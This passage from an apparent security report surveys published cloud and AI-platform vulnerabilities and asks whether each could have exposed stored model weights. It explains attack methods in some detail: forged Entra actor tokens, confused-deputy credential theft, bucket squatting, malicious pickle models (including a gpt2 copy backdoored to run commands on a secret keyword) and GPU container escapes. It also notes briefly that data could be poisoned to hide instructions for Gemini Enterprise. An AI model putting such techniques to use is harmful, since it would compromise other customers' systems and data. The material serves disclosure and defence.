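Oracle's rules require three permissions to attach a disk. Two cover the machine and the attachment, and an attacker could grant both within their own account. The third is permission to write to the disk, which must come from the disk's owner. Wiz's *AttachMe* explains that Oracle's service did not properly check this third permission. The service did check ownership when the researchers requested details of a disk they had no right to use, and it refused the request, but it let them attach the same disk and read and change its contents.

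The victim did not have to do anything during the attack, but three conditions had to hold:

- **Identifier:** the attacker had to know the disk's identifier.
- **Location:** the attacker's machine had to be in the same "availability domain", a subdivision of a region. A region has no more than three, so the attacker could try them all.
- **State:** the disk had to be detached from any machine, or set up for several machines to share.

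None of these was much of an obstacle. Wiz found disk identifiers in public code, including in one of Oracle's own projects on GitHub. Detached disks were also common, because Oracle kept a machine's boot disk by default after the customer deleted the machine. Oracle's customers kept disks for much longer than the hour that a workspace lasted in the CosMiss case, and they did not treat the identifiers as secret. Oracle therefore could not have argued, as Microsoft could, that nobody would guess a random, short-lived identifier.

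An attacker could have searched a disk for passwords and keys, or altered the operating system on a boot disk to run the attacker's code the next time a machine started from that disk. The owner probably would not have noticed, because the record of the attachment was in the attacker's account.

Wiz reported AttachMe on June 9, and Oracle fixed it for all customers by the next day. Adding a missing permission check is a much smaller job than replacing a credential that a whole service depends on, as Microsoft had to do after CosmosEscape. Wiz does not say in its account how long the flaw had existed or whether Oracle looked for attacks before the fix.

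### Entra ID actor tokens: any user in any tenant

In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema of Outsider Security found a flaw with a wider reach than AttachMe, which exposed certain disks. It affected Entra ID, the directory that controls who can use Azure. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could pose as any user in almost any other tenant, including the Global Administrators, who control everything in it. His write-up, *One Token to rule them all*, excludes only tenants in the separate national clouds, which he could not test.

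The flaw involved a little-known kind of credential called an actor token. Microsoft's email service, Exchange, sometimes fetches something from another Microsoft service on a user's behalf. To do this, it requests an actor token, which Microsoft signs, and puts it inside a second token that names the user. The second token is unsigned, so anyone who holds an actor token can put any user's name in it, and can keep doing so for 24 hours because the actor token can't be revoked.

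Customers could obtain an actor token for their own tenant. The unsigned outer token also named a tenant, and the receiving program was supposed to check that it matched the actor token's tenant. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for reading and changing the directory, did not perform this check.

Mollema discovered this while preparing a conference talk. He changed the tenant in the outer token to another of his test tenants and expected a refusal, but the interface returned an error that the user did not exist, which suggested that it had accepted the token. He then filled in a real user from that tenant and got the data he requested. In 2023 intruders had forged tokens with a signing key stolen from Microsoft, but Mollema needed no stolen key because Microsoft had issued him a genuine actor token.

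An attacker would have needed a company's tenant identifier, which is public, and the internal number of any one of its users. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess one in minutes to hours. Posing as that user, the attacker could list the Global Administrators and then pose as one of them. The victim did not have to click or install anything. No setting would have stopped the attack, because actor tokens bypass Conditional Access, the rules that companies use to restrict sign-ins.

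Guest accounts would have let the attack spread between tenants. When a company invites an outsider into its tenant, its directory stores the guest's ID number from their home tenant. An attacker could read those numbers, pose as the guests in their home tenants, and repeat the process with the guests listed there. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been compromised early, since customers often invite its consultants. Mollema thought an attacker could have gathered enough information to compromise most of the world's tenants within minutes. He tested only the individual steps, in his own tenants, so the speed is an estimate, but it is plausible because each step took very few requests.

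Microsoft received the report on July 14, 2025, and fixed the flaw worldwide by July 17. In August it also stopped customers from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface in this way. The Stack's *Cross-tenant Azure bug upgraded to perfect 10* reports that Microsoft later raised the severity score from 9 to 10, the maximum.

Microsoft told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. Customers have little way to check this, because neither requesting an actor token nor reading the directory through the old interface left a log entry. Changing the directory usually did leave an entry, recognizable because it combined an administrator's account name with the display name of Exchange. Mollema published a search for such entries. A customer who runs it and finds nothing can be fairly confident that nobody used the flaw to create accounts or grant permissions, but can't rule out that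 somebody copied the list of users.

### Valid tokens from the wrong tenant

Other Azure services have failed to check whether a user was entitled to another tenant's data. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903* (2026) describes such a flaw in the Azure SRE Agent, an AI system that helps engineers run their cloud services. The agent checked that a user's token was valid but not that the user had any right to the tenant in question, so outsiders could watch another company's commands, AI conversations and credentials as they appeared. This is an easy mistake to make on a shared identity system. Entra ID issues tokens to the users of every tenant, including a free one that an attacker has just set up, so a valid token shows only that its holder belongs to some tenant.

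Attackers could bypass the permission checks in Azure Automation, which runs maintenance jobs for customers. Shay Shavit, a researcher at Microsoft, presented the details in August 2026. According to *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* (Witts, 2026), the service decided whether a request needed authorization by looking at its whole web address, including optional parameters that the sender could add. Adding one parameter was enough to avoid the check. A stricter check protected the account's service identity, but it was case-sensitive and the program behind it was not, so changing one letter to a capital avoided that check too.

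An attacker with any Azure account could have obtained another customer's service identity this way if that customer's automation account was open to the internet, as it was by default. These identities tend to have broad permissions because automation jobs touch many systems. Witts reports no known attacks. Microsoft patched the flaws and added a check in the program that carries out the request, which is a better place for it because every request must pass through there.

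### Apigee and the confused deputy

Wiz's researchers read other customers' S3 buckets by using a privileged AWS service as a confused deputy. In this kind of attack, the storage system may work correctly. It checks that the deputy has permission to read the file and returns the file, because the request doesn't show that an unauthorized party chose it.

Google's Apigee, which passes outside requests to a company's own servers, has provided two examples. In one, GatewayToHeaven, researchers took over a pipeline and reached logs belonging to every Apigee customer. Amiad writes that the attack began with a simple confused deputy. Apigee forwards requests to whatever server the customer specifies, and Amiad specified the metadata service. That service rejects requests marked as having come through a proxy, but customers could tell Apigee to remove the mark. Apigee then fetched the credential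 for its own service identity and returned it to him.

That credential worked only within Amiad's own tenant project, but he could use it to copy the disks there and study them. He learned that the analytics pipeline ran under a different identity and loaded program files from a bucket he could write to. He replaced one of the files with his own version and sent the pipeline so many fake events that Google started another machine, and that machine loaded his file. Google had cut these machines off from the internet, but they could still reach its storage service, so his code saved the pipeline's credential to a bucket he controlled.

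This second credential let Amiad read records of requests to all of Apigee's customers. One record, from a large e-commerce company, contained a shopper's access token in readable form, which an attacker could have used to pose as the shopper. It also allowed changes to the shared storage, though Amiad did not try any for fear of damaging live systems. GCVE's *CVE-2025-13292* (2025) confirms that the flaw gave both read and write access.

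Customers were exposed simply by using Apigee. Amiad says in *Preemptively Mitigating Cross-Tenant Vulnerabilities* that Google confirmed nobody had abused the flaw. He adds that customers who kept secrets out of web addresses, or who had turned analytics off, had less data at risk. Customers who used Apigee Hybrid, the version that runs on their own servers, were not affected.

In June 2026 the security company Tenable reported a second Apigee flaw in *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy*. This attack also started with a credential from the metadata service, so Google had evidently not closed every route to it after GatewayToHeaven. The credential gave the attacker control over the tables where Apigee kept that customer's usage statistics. When a customer asks for statistics, one of Google's own services reads the table and reports its contents.

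Tenable replaced the table with a "view", which looks like a table but fetches its contents from elsewhere when read. The view pointed to another customer's files. Google's service read them with its own broad permissions and returned their contents as if they were usage statistics. The researchers chose what the service read without ever holding its powerful credential.

An attacker could have read files that Apigee stored for other customers, including credentials and the addresses of their internal servers, as well as some of Google's production files. The attacker needed to know the name of the victim's storage bucket, but could then list everything in it. As with GatewayToHeaven, customers were vulnerable simply because they used Apigee.

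OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12879* (2026) gives June 12 as the date of the patch, eight days after Tenable's report. Google fixed the flaw by checking queries more strictly before its service runs them. This should stop the attack, but it depends on the check blocking every dangerous query. As with the Cosmos DB gateway, limiting the service to one customer's files at a time would be safer.

Reporting tools are prone to the same problem because they often run queries with one person's permissions and show the results to someone else. The Hacker News' *New LeakyLooker Flaws in Google Looker* (2026) covers nine cross-tenant flaws that Tenable found in Looker Studio, Google's reporting tool. The flaws could have let attackers run their own queries on victims' databases, in one case with credentials the tool had stored. In Azure Data Explorer, an attacker could steal data from a victim's cluster by sharing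 a dashboard containing malicious queries, according to Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026).

### Bucket names claimed in advance

Bucket squatting also lets an attacker get data without sending any requests to the victim's account. Each storage bucket name on Google Cloud is unique across all customers. Some Google services created a bucket for the customer the first time they needed one and gave it a predictable name. If a bucket with that name already existed, the service used it without checking who owned it. An attacker who predicted the name and created the bucket first would receive the victim's files.

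Amiad's *Kicking the Bucket* describes three Google products with this flaw. In each case, the attacker had to claim the bucket's name, and the victim then had to use a feature that needed the bucket. Customers whose bucket already existed were safe.

Gemini Enterprise is an AI product that answers questions and automates work using a company's own data. It copied data from some sources into a temporary bucket before importing it. An attacker who had the victim's project number, which Amiad says is easy to find, could guess the rest of the bucket's name and then read the company's data before it was imported. The attacker could also change the data to make the AI give false answers, or hide instructions in it for the AI to follow.

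Cloud Run, which runs customers' containers, let customers connect a folder in a container to a storage bucket. If the customer did not choose a bucket, Cloud Run picked the name, and an attacker could predict it from the public web address of the customer's service. An attacker who claimed the bucket could read and change every file in the folder as the container used it.

The flaw in Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, was worse because it could give the attacker control of an engineer's computer. Vertex AI's Python library saved records of experiments to a bucket with a predictable name. Some records were in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker could wait for an engineer to save an experiment, put malicious code in the file, and gain access to the engineer's machine and identity when the engineer loaded it.

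Amiad says Google fixed all three before anyone exploited them. The service could have prevented the problem either by adding a long random string to the bucket name or by checking that the bucket belonged to the customer before using it.

### Credential theft through Vertex AI Workbench

Vertex AI Workbench gives engineers a notebook on a Google machine, much like the Cosmos DB notebooks. In one mode, the notebook runs with the identity of a single named user, so it can open whatever that user can. Google protected these notebooks more tightly than others by blocking remote logins and custom start-up scripts.

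Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* shows how an attacker could get around this. The attacker created a notebook in their own project and named the victim as its user, even if the victim worked for a different company. The attack required the victim to have authorised Workbench to act for them and to click a button to open the notebook. Google then placed the victim's credential on the attacker's machine, where the extra protections should have kept it safe.

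One of Google's start-up scripts leaked the victim's credential. The script sent a report on whether the machine had started properly, along with whatever credential the machine had, to an address that the attacker could change. Normally it ran only when the machine first started, before any user's credential was there. But upgrading the notebook made the script run again when the victim's credential was on the machine, and it sent that credential to the attacker.

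The attacker gained the victim's access to Google Cloud. Tenable calls this a full account takeover, though what the attacker could do depended on the victim's permissions. The attacker also had to persuade the victim to open the notebook. This is an obstacle, but an engineer who uses notebooks every day would not be suspicious of a link to one on Google's own website.

Tenable reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google confirmed a fix in February 2026. Google removed the script from new notebook machines and stopped customers from changing the address.

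### Which flaws could have exposed stored weights

None of these researchers tried to take a model's weights. Whether an attacker could have done so depends on what each flaw gave access to and where a laboratory keeps its files.

| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Could an attacker have reached stored weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OMIGOD | Use an Azure service that installed OMI | Yes, if the machine held them or its identity could read them. A remote attack also needed an open port |
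| AttachMe | Leave a disk detached or shareable | Yes, if they were on that disk |
| Actor tokens | Nothing | Yes, if they were in Azure |
| Azure Automation | Leave the account open to the internet | Yes, if its service identity could read them |
| Both Apigee flaws | Use Apigee | Not directly, though stolen credentials might have led further |
| Gemini Enterprise bucket | Import data from certain sources | Unlikely, since it handled business data |
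| Cloud Run bucket | Connect a folder without choosing a bucket | Only if the victim put them in that folder |
| Vertex AI bucket | Save an experiment and load it again | Yes, if the engineer could read them |
| Vertex AI Workbench | Click to open a notebook | Yes, if the victim could read them |

The Apigee flaws posed the least risk to model weights, because both exposed Apigee's own storage rather than customers' buckets. A laboratory that used Apigee in front of its models might have had its users' access tokens exposed. An attacker could then have queried the model as those users, but could not have copied it.

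In several of the other cases, the attacker would have gained an identity that the laboratory had allowed to read the weights. The storage service would have followed its permissions correctly in releasing the file, and its log would have recorded a read by an employee or server that normally reads it. A laboratory can reduce this risk by allowing very few people and machines to read the weights. If only three engineers can read them, an attack aimed at engineers in general will probably compromise someone without access.

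Limiting access in this way would not have stopped an attacker with an actor token. Mollema explains that a Global Administrator can grant themselves rights over any Azure subscription in the tenant, so the attacker could have added a name to the list, however short it was. This would normally have left an entry in the audit log, but anyone who did not know about the odd mention of Exchange would have thought a real administrator had made the change.

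## Research break-ins at AI hosting platforms in 2024

AI hosting platforms store customers' models and run them on the platform's own GPUs. A model file can contain code, which the platform runs when it loads the model, so an attacker doesn't first have to break out of a query language, as Avrahami and Maman did to run programs on Cosmos DB's servers. In 2024 Wiz published accounts of how its researchers had run code this way to break into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core.

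The chapter *AI/ML Services Attack Surface* in *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes these platforms as ordinary shared computing with a thin layer of AI on top. The main concern is therefore what a customer's code can reach once it is running. The chapter adds that the code often runs under the provider's own identity, and that nothing looks unusual in the provider's logs because the platform routinely loads models and runs training jobs.

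### Models that are also programs

A model file has to store both the weights and how they fit together. Many developers save their models with pickle, the Python format that Vertex AI also used for some experiment records. Pickle turns almost any object in a program into a file and back. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models, used it by default.

A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. An instruction can call a function, and the program loading the file runs that function without checking what it does. The function normally rebuilds part of the model, but whoever made the file can choose one that runs commands on the computer before the model makes any predictions. Python's documentation warns people not to load pickle files they don't trust.

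Safetensors, a format that Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face developed as a replacement, stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Loading a Safetensors file copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. The security company Trail of Bits has audited Safetensors.

Even with a safer file format, some program has to use the weights to compute predictions. The customer contributes only data if the platform supplies that program, but if the customer supplies it, the platform is still running a stranger's code. Replicate accepts whole containers from its customers, and SAP AI Core accepts instructions for running a training job. A complete ban on pickle would have closed only one of the paths Wiz found in 2024, the one through Hugging Face's shared inference service.

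In its reply to Wiz's research, Hugging Face said it had chosen a middle course between banning pickle and doing nothing, because so many people still used the format. It scans pickle files and puts warnings on the dangerous ones. It also complained that other open-source projects and large technology companies had done little to help. According to Wiz, however, Hugging Face would still run a model on its own machines after its scanner had marked the file as dangerous. The warning might help someone decide whether to download the file, but it did not protect Hugging Face's servers.

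People who download models need the warnings. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a set of malicious models on Hugging Face, 95% of which used PyTorch. About a fifth of them opened a connection through which an outsider could in theory control the user's device. At least some may have been security researchers' experiments, since many appeared to come from a South Korean research network. Hugging Face has kept adding to its scanning. VirusTotal (2025) announced a collaboration with Hugging Face and support for several tools that look for unsafe model files.

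### Hugging Face: a model that could take on its server's identity

Hugging Face is a website where people share models and datasets. SC Media cites a Forbes figure of 50,000 organizations using the site to store them, and dates Wiz's report to April 4, 2024. Hugging Face suffered an actual intrusion in July 2026.

Wiz's researchers started with the Inference API, a shared service that lets people try a model on the website without installing anything. They copied gpt2, a legitimate language model, and altered its pickle file so that loading it would give them remote control of the container it ran in. They uploaded the altered model privately and requested a prediction, which made Hugging Face load the file and gave them that control. Later they made a more convenient version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command whenever a message contained their secret keyword.

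The container ran in a Kubernetes cluster that Hugging Face hosted on AWS. Kubernetes is a widely used program that spreads containers across many machines, in small groups called pods. From their pod, the researchers could contact the metadata service of the machine it ran on, which gave them the machine's AWS identity. They could exchange this identity for a Kubernetes credential, which each machine needs to take part in the cluster.

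The exchange required the cluster's name, which the researchers failed to guess after several tries. But AWS's default settings let the machine's identity look up details of the company's servers, and a label on those servers included the name.

With the machine's credential, the researchers listed all the pods in the cluster. They also read "secrets", the passwords and keys Kubernetes stores for the programs it runs, and showed that these would let them move further into the cluster. Wiz says secrets in a shared environment may often lead to other customers' data. Its account of the attack doesn't describe opening any particular customer's model.

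Wiz recommended a setting that limits how far the metadata service's replies can travel, so that they reach the machine but not the containers running on it. It called the gap a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service. Wiz had seen it often enough to make it a puzzle in a public hacking game before this, so other companies besides Hugging Face probably had the same problem.

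### The second path, through Spaces

Spaces is a separate Hugging Face service that hosts small AI applications. The customer provides instructions for building a container, which Hugging Face then builds and runs. The researchers first put their code in the instructions that run when the application starts, but it ran in a well-restricted environment. So they moved the code to the instructions that run during the build, which happens in a different environment.

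The build machine was connected to an internal container registry, where Hugging Face stored finished containers. The registry also held other customers' containers and did not restrict access by customer, so the researchers could download or overwrite any of them. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy, which Hugging Face would then have run as if it were the original.

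This path needed neither pickle nor the metadata service. Wiz recommended that even internal registries require a login. That control is easy to leave out because the registry was not open to the internet, and its designers may have assumed that only Hugging Face's own systems would contact it.

Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved all the issues. It had also divided up the areas where it runs models and strengthened their security. In the same announcement, it said it had started using Wiz's products to monitor its systems. Its reply is therefore a less independent confirmation than Microsoft's was for Cosmos DB, though a company has little reason to admit to a weakness it didn't have.

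### Replicate: other customers' prompts in a shared queue

Replicate lets developers run their own or other people's AI models through a web interface. Customers package each model with Cog, a tool that produces a container with the model and everything it needs to run. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers uploaded a malicious Cog container to Replicate and ran code in it as root.

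Neither of the Hugging Face routes was available on Replicate, because the container had no special privileges over its host machine and no Kubernetes credential. The researchers noticed an open network connection that belonged to a program they couldn't see, and concluded that another container in the same pod was sharing their network. Containers in a Kubernetes pod share a network by design, but Wiz says development teams often don't know this.

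The researchers had root access and the network privileges Replicate had left them, so they could read the unencrypted traffic between the neighbouring container and a Redis server. Redis holds data in memory for quick access, and Replicate was using it to queue customers' requests. The server required a password, which the researchers couldn't find, but the neighbouring container had already logged in, so they injected their own commands into its connection.

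The queue held requests from many customers. Each request included the user's prompt, a model identifier, some details about the user, and an address for notifications about the result. The researchers planned their test around a request from a second account of their own. Redis didn't let them edit a queued request, so they took one out, changed the address to a server they controlled, and put it back. Their server received the prompt and then the model's answer. They also showed they could alter the answer.

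An attacker could have done this to other customers, reading their prompts and changing the outputs they received. Wiz says an attacker could also have queried customers' private models. That would not have given the attacker the weights, and Wiz doesn't describe copying any model files from Replicate.

Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post by nickstenning on Replicate's blog, says the company fully mitigated the flaw within 24 hours. Replicate encrypted its internal traffic and removed the network privileges that had let a model's container listen in. In May, The Hacker News said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

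These changes protected the path to the central queue, but customers' requests still went through that one queue. Ben-Sasson and Riancho of Wiz describe reaching it again, this time through a flaw in NVIDIA's container software.

### SAP AI Core: one user number outside the firewall

SAP sells software that large companies use for accounts, inventory and payroll, and its AI Core service trains and runs models on that kind of data. In Wiz's *SAPwned*, the researchers started with an ordinary customer account that could create AI projects. They submitted a file describing a training job, and SAP ran their code in a pod, as it would for any customer.

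The researchers faced more defenses at SAP than at Replicate. A program called Istio, running in a second container in the same pod, blocked nearly all network traffic. Another program checked each job's settings before the job started and rejected dangerous settings, such as running as root.

The checker missed two settings. One let the researchers' container see the programs in the neighbouring container, which exposed Istio's access token for a central server that held network configurations. The other let them choose any user number except root's. The blocking rules exempted Istio's user number because Istio's own traffic has to pass freely, so the researchers bypassed the rules by using that number.

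In ChaosDB the researchers had to delete the notebook's firewall rules. At SAP, the customer could simply fill in a form as Istio.

Behind the firewall, SAP's internal services mostly trusted anyone who could contact them:

- **Log storage:** a logging program gave out its full configuration on request, including AWS keys to a store of logs. Some came from AI Core's own services, which SAP said weren't sensitive, and some from customers' pods.
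- **File shares:** six shared drives required no login. They held code and training data in folders labelled by customer number.
- **Software installer:** a program for installing software on the cluster also required no login. It revealed passwords for SAP's internal stores of containers and software, with permission to change what was in them.

The installer also installed any package it received. The researchers sent it one that created a new pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. With those rights, an attacker could have taken models, data and code directly from other customers' pods.

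The administrator rights also gave access to the cluster's stored secrets, which is the finding most relevant to weights that a laboratory keeps elsewhere. Customers give AI Core the keys to their accounts with other providers so that it can fetch training data. Wiz's own AI Core account held keys to its AWS account, an SAP database and a container store, and the researchers read all of them in plain text. A company could have good isolation at AWS and still lose its files there, because AWS would have accepted the key that SAP was holding. How much an attacker could take would depend on the key's permissions, which might cover one folder of training data or the whole account.

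SAP took longer than Replicate to fix its flaws. Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets on February 16. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed the fix using two new vulnerabilities. SAP finished fixing everything on May 15, and Wiz published its findings on July 17. SAP said it had fixed all the problems before publication (Schuman, 2024, *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI*).

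### Did Wiz reach millions of models?

The detailed reports support some of Wiz's claims better than others.

| Platform | What the researchers did | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, shared inference | Ran code, took on the machine's identity, listed the cluster's pods, read secrets | An attacker could get other customers' models |
| Hugging Face, Spaces | Found that they could read and overwrite containers in a shared registry | An attacker could plant code in customers' applications |
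| Replicate | Diverted a request, read the prompt and answer, changed the answer | An attacker could do this to every customer and query private models |
| SAP AI Core | Listed customers' files, became cluster administrator, read their own account's cloud keys | An attacker could take other customers' models and tamper with their results |

Wiz wrote in its April 2024 report that attackers "may be able to access the millions of private AI models and apps" held by AI hosting providers across the industry. CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* applied that figure to Hugging Face alone.

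Wiz's own wording then got stronger. Black Hat's *Isolation or Hallucination* (2024), the summary of the researchers' conference talk, says that they gained access to customers' private models, weights, datasets and prompts. Interviewed for TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz said, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts." By the following spring, the notice for another talk, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik's *The Problem with AI Cloud* (2025), described the researchers demonstrating how attackers "can compromise" millions of such artifacts.

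Two later sources suggest that the researchers gained more access than the April report describes. A later entry in Wiz's catalogue of cloud incidents says they accessed other Hugging Face customers' models, applications and datasets. In *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap*, a podcast recorded after the talk, Laliberte and Nachreiner (2024) understood that Wiz could read and write every public and private model on the site. Their account is second-hand, but the talk may well have included details that Wiz left out of its written account.

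Most likely, Wiz obtained credentials that could open a very large number of files, and "accessed" means that it could have opened them. Wiz doesn't explain how it arrived at a figure in the millions, and Hugging Face neither confirmed nor disputed the number in its reply. Wiz also said that no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP, which fits with "accessed" only if the researchers looked at very little of what they could reach. For a customer deciding whether to put valuable weights on such a platform, the difference between being able to open files and opening them matters less than it might seem, because a credential that opens every customer's models is a serious problem even if the person who found it opened few of them.

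### How much of this was about AI

Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, told TechTarget that containers are not a secure enough barrier between customers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho likewise recommend virtual machines or specially hardened containers. The advice is reasonable, but the three break-ins are weak evidence for it. None of the steps Wiz describes required a flaw in the shared kernel, although Wiz refers to "container escape techniques". The researchers got out through a metadata service, an open registry, a shared network and a badly chosen exemption.

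Putting each customer's container in a virtual machine would not by itself have prevented these break-ins. A virtual machine that can fetch its host cluster's credentials has the same problem as a container that can. At Replicate, a virtual machine around the whole pod would also have contained the neighbouring container and its connection to the queue. Wiz draws a better lesson from the SAP case, saying that requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

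Jeff Pollard, an analyst at Forrester, told Schuman that SAP's problems were real but mostly configuration mistakes that could endanger data in any cloud. Wiz argues that AI services are more susceptible because they have to run customers' code. Pollard is right about the individual mistakes, which any engineer who runs Kubernetes would recognise, but Wiz is right that they are more dangerous on a platform that runs customers' code. For example, an internal service without a login is a modest risk when only employees' programs can contact it, but a serious one when any customer can run a program that does.

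### ModeLeak: theft inside one customer's project

An attacker can steal a model from a hosting platform without crossing the boundary between customers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two flaws in Google's Vertex AI that exposed models to other users and programs within the same customer's project. The Hacker News covered the findings in November 2024.

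Unit 42's *ModeLeak* starts with custom training jobs. Someone with permission to create such a job could run code under a Google service identity, which by default could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also read the project's databases. A junior engineer with only that permission could therefore have obtained nearly all the company's data in that project.

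For the second flaw, Unit 42 imagined an attacker uploading a poisoned model to a public site and a data scientist unknowingly deploying it on Vertex AI. To test this, the researchers exported a harmless model, replaced its container with one that gave them remote control, and deployed the model in their own test project.

The poisoned model ran under an identity with read-only access, which was enough to list and download the project's other deployed models, including those that other teams had put on a different cluster. Google had disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models on its website. But the identity could read the storage buckets that held their adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning produces, so the researchers copied them. Unit 42 describes taking the adapters but not the large Google models that they modify.

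All of these models belonged to Unit 42's own project. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface* presents them as competitors' models, which goes beyond what Unit 42 demonstrated. Unit 42 came closest to crossing a boundary when it downloaded some container images from Google's restricted internal stores, but it could not tell how much else in those stores was exposed.

Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 advises customers to keep testing and production in separate projects and to let very few people deploy models next to sensitive ones. ModeLeak shows that an account boundary does not protect a laboratory from a malicious model it has brought into its own account.

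Vertex AI has had related problems since then. In 2026 Unit 42 showed how an AI agent on the platform could compromise a customer's whole Google Cloud environment, and Google revised its documentation to explain which identities and resources such agents use.

Another flaw found in 2026 did cross between customers. It was the same kind of bucket squatting that Amiad found in Vertex AI experiment records, but here the file was the model itself. An attacker who knew the customer's project ID could receive any model that the customer uploaded without choosing a storage bucket. Unit 42 explains that the attacker then had a short time to swap in a malicious model, which would run the attacker's code when the customer deployed it. The attacker could steal the weights without making the swap, because the customer's software had already sent them to the attacker's bucket.

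## Escapes from GPU containers

At Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, Wiz's researchers reached beyond their containers through poorly protected services nearby. They also looked for flaws in the software that starts containers on GPU servers. AI platforms often run several customers' containers on one GPU, and Wiz says its researchers first considered whether the GPU itself might leak one customer's models or prompts to another. They set that question aside when they found a more promising target, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

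The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is open-source software that lets containers use NVIDIA GPUs. Many AI platforms and ready-made machine images include it, and a companion product, the GPU Operator, installs it across Kubernetes clusters. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore endanger the customers of many providers at once, whereas a flaw in Cosmos DB endangers only Microsoft's customers.

NVIDIA has disclosed at least four serious flaws in the toolkit since 2024. The table lists each flaw's CVE number (its ID in the public catalogue of software flaws) and its severity score out of 10. The scores come from The Hacker News, except the last, which comes from Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*.

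| Flaw | Made public | Score | Root cause | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | The toolkit checked a path but used it after it had changed | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | The first fix was incomplete | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 9.0 | A root program on the host accepted settings from the container image | 1.17.8 |
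| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Another gap between checking and using | 1.19.1 |

### What the toolkit does before the customer's code starts

A container image is a packaged file system with some settings, and whoever builds the image chooses both. To use a GPU, a container also needs access to the hardware and to NVIDIA's libraries, which the toolkit adds while the container is starting. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists its parts as a runtime, a hook (a program that runs at a set point during start-up) and a library with a command-line tool. Wiz describes how they work with Docker, a popular program for running containers:

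1. Docker writes a description of the new container and passes it to NVIDIA's runtime, which adds the hook.
2. A standard program called runc begins setting up the container and then calls the hook.
3. The hook "mounts" the GPU and its libraries, which means that it makes them appear inside the container's file system.
4. Control returns to runc, which finishes applying the security restrictions and starts the customer's program.

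The third step is risky even though none of the customer's code is running yet. The hook runs as root on the host and works on a file system that a stranger may have designed, before some of the container's restrictions are in force. If the hook follows a misleading path or accepts a harmful setting, it can become a confused deputy, using its power over the whole machine on an attacker's behalf.

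### A path that changed after the check

An image can carry its own copies of some NVIDIA libraries, for compatibility between versions. The toolkit looked for them in a particular folder and mounted them where the container's programs would find them. It checked that every path stayed inside the container before mounting anything, then mounted the libraries one at a time without checking again.

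Each mount can change the file system. Wiz built an image in which the first mount replaced the contents of the folder the toolkit was working through. As a result, the next path on the list, which had led to an ordinary file when the toolkit checked it, led out of the container to the root of the host's file system. The toolkit then mounted all of the host's files inside the container.

The attack Wiz describes didn't require the attacker to act quickly, because the toolkit made the change itself, even though catalogues call the flaw a race condition.

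The container could read the host's files at this point but not alter them. But Linux lets a program use a socket, a connection point between programs on one machine, even when the surrounding files are read-only. One of the host's sockets accepted commands for Docker, and the researchers used it to start a second container with full privileges, which gave them control of the host.

The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google product that isolates containers more strongly than usual. Wiz confirmed that the host's files could appear inside a gVisor container, although taking over the host required changes to the attack on some Linux systems. gVisor helped less here because the toolkit did the mounting from the host, outside the protected container. Ben-Sasson and Riancho still recommend gVisor as a safer container technology, and it may well stop other attacks.

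Wiz reported the flaw on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on September 26. OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) gives it a lower score of 8.3, on the assumption that the attacker needs someone else to take an action, such as running a malicious image. That assumption is fair for a company that runs only its own containers, but not for a platform that accepts customers' images, because the attacker can submit one.

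### The incomplete fix

NVIDIA's security team then found that its patch had not fully solved the problem. The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, was in the same mounting code, according to a February 2025 advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, which handles researchers' reports of flaws. The Zero Day Initiative credits Dre Cura of Trend Micro with a report and attributes the flaw to a lack of locking, meaning that the toolkit did not stop files from changing while it worked on them.

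A company that promptly installed the September patch was therefore still exposed until the second fix in February 2025, and probably believed it was safe. Wiz withheld the technical details from September until NVIDIA had fixed both flaws. This was a good decision, since understanding the first attack would have made the second easier to find.

### NVIDIAScape: a setting inherited from the image

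Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz broke the toolkit in a different way at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025. They won $30,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025).

This flaw involved environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. An image can define them for the customer's program, but Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's hooks also inherited them, even though it ran as root on the host. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library when it starts. The hook's working directory was in the container's file system, so an attacker could put a malicious library in the image and set this variable to make the hook load it.

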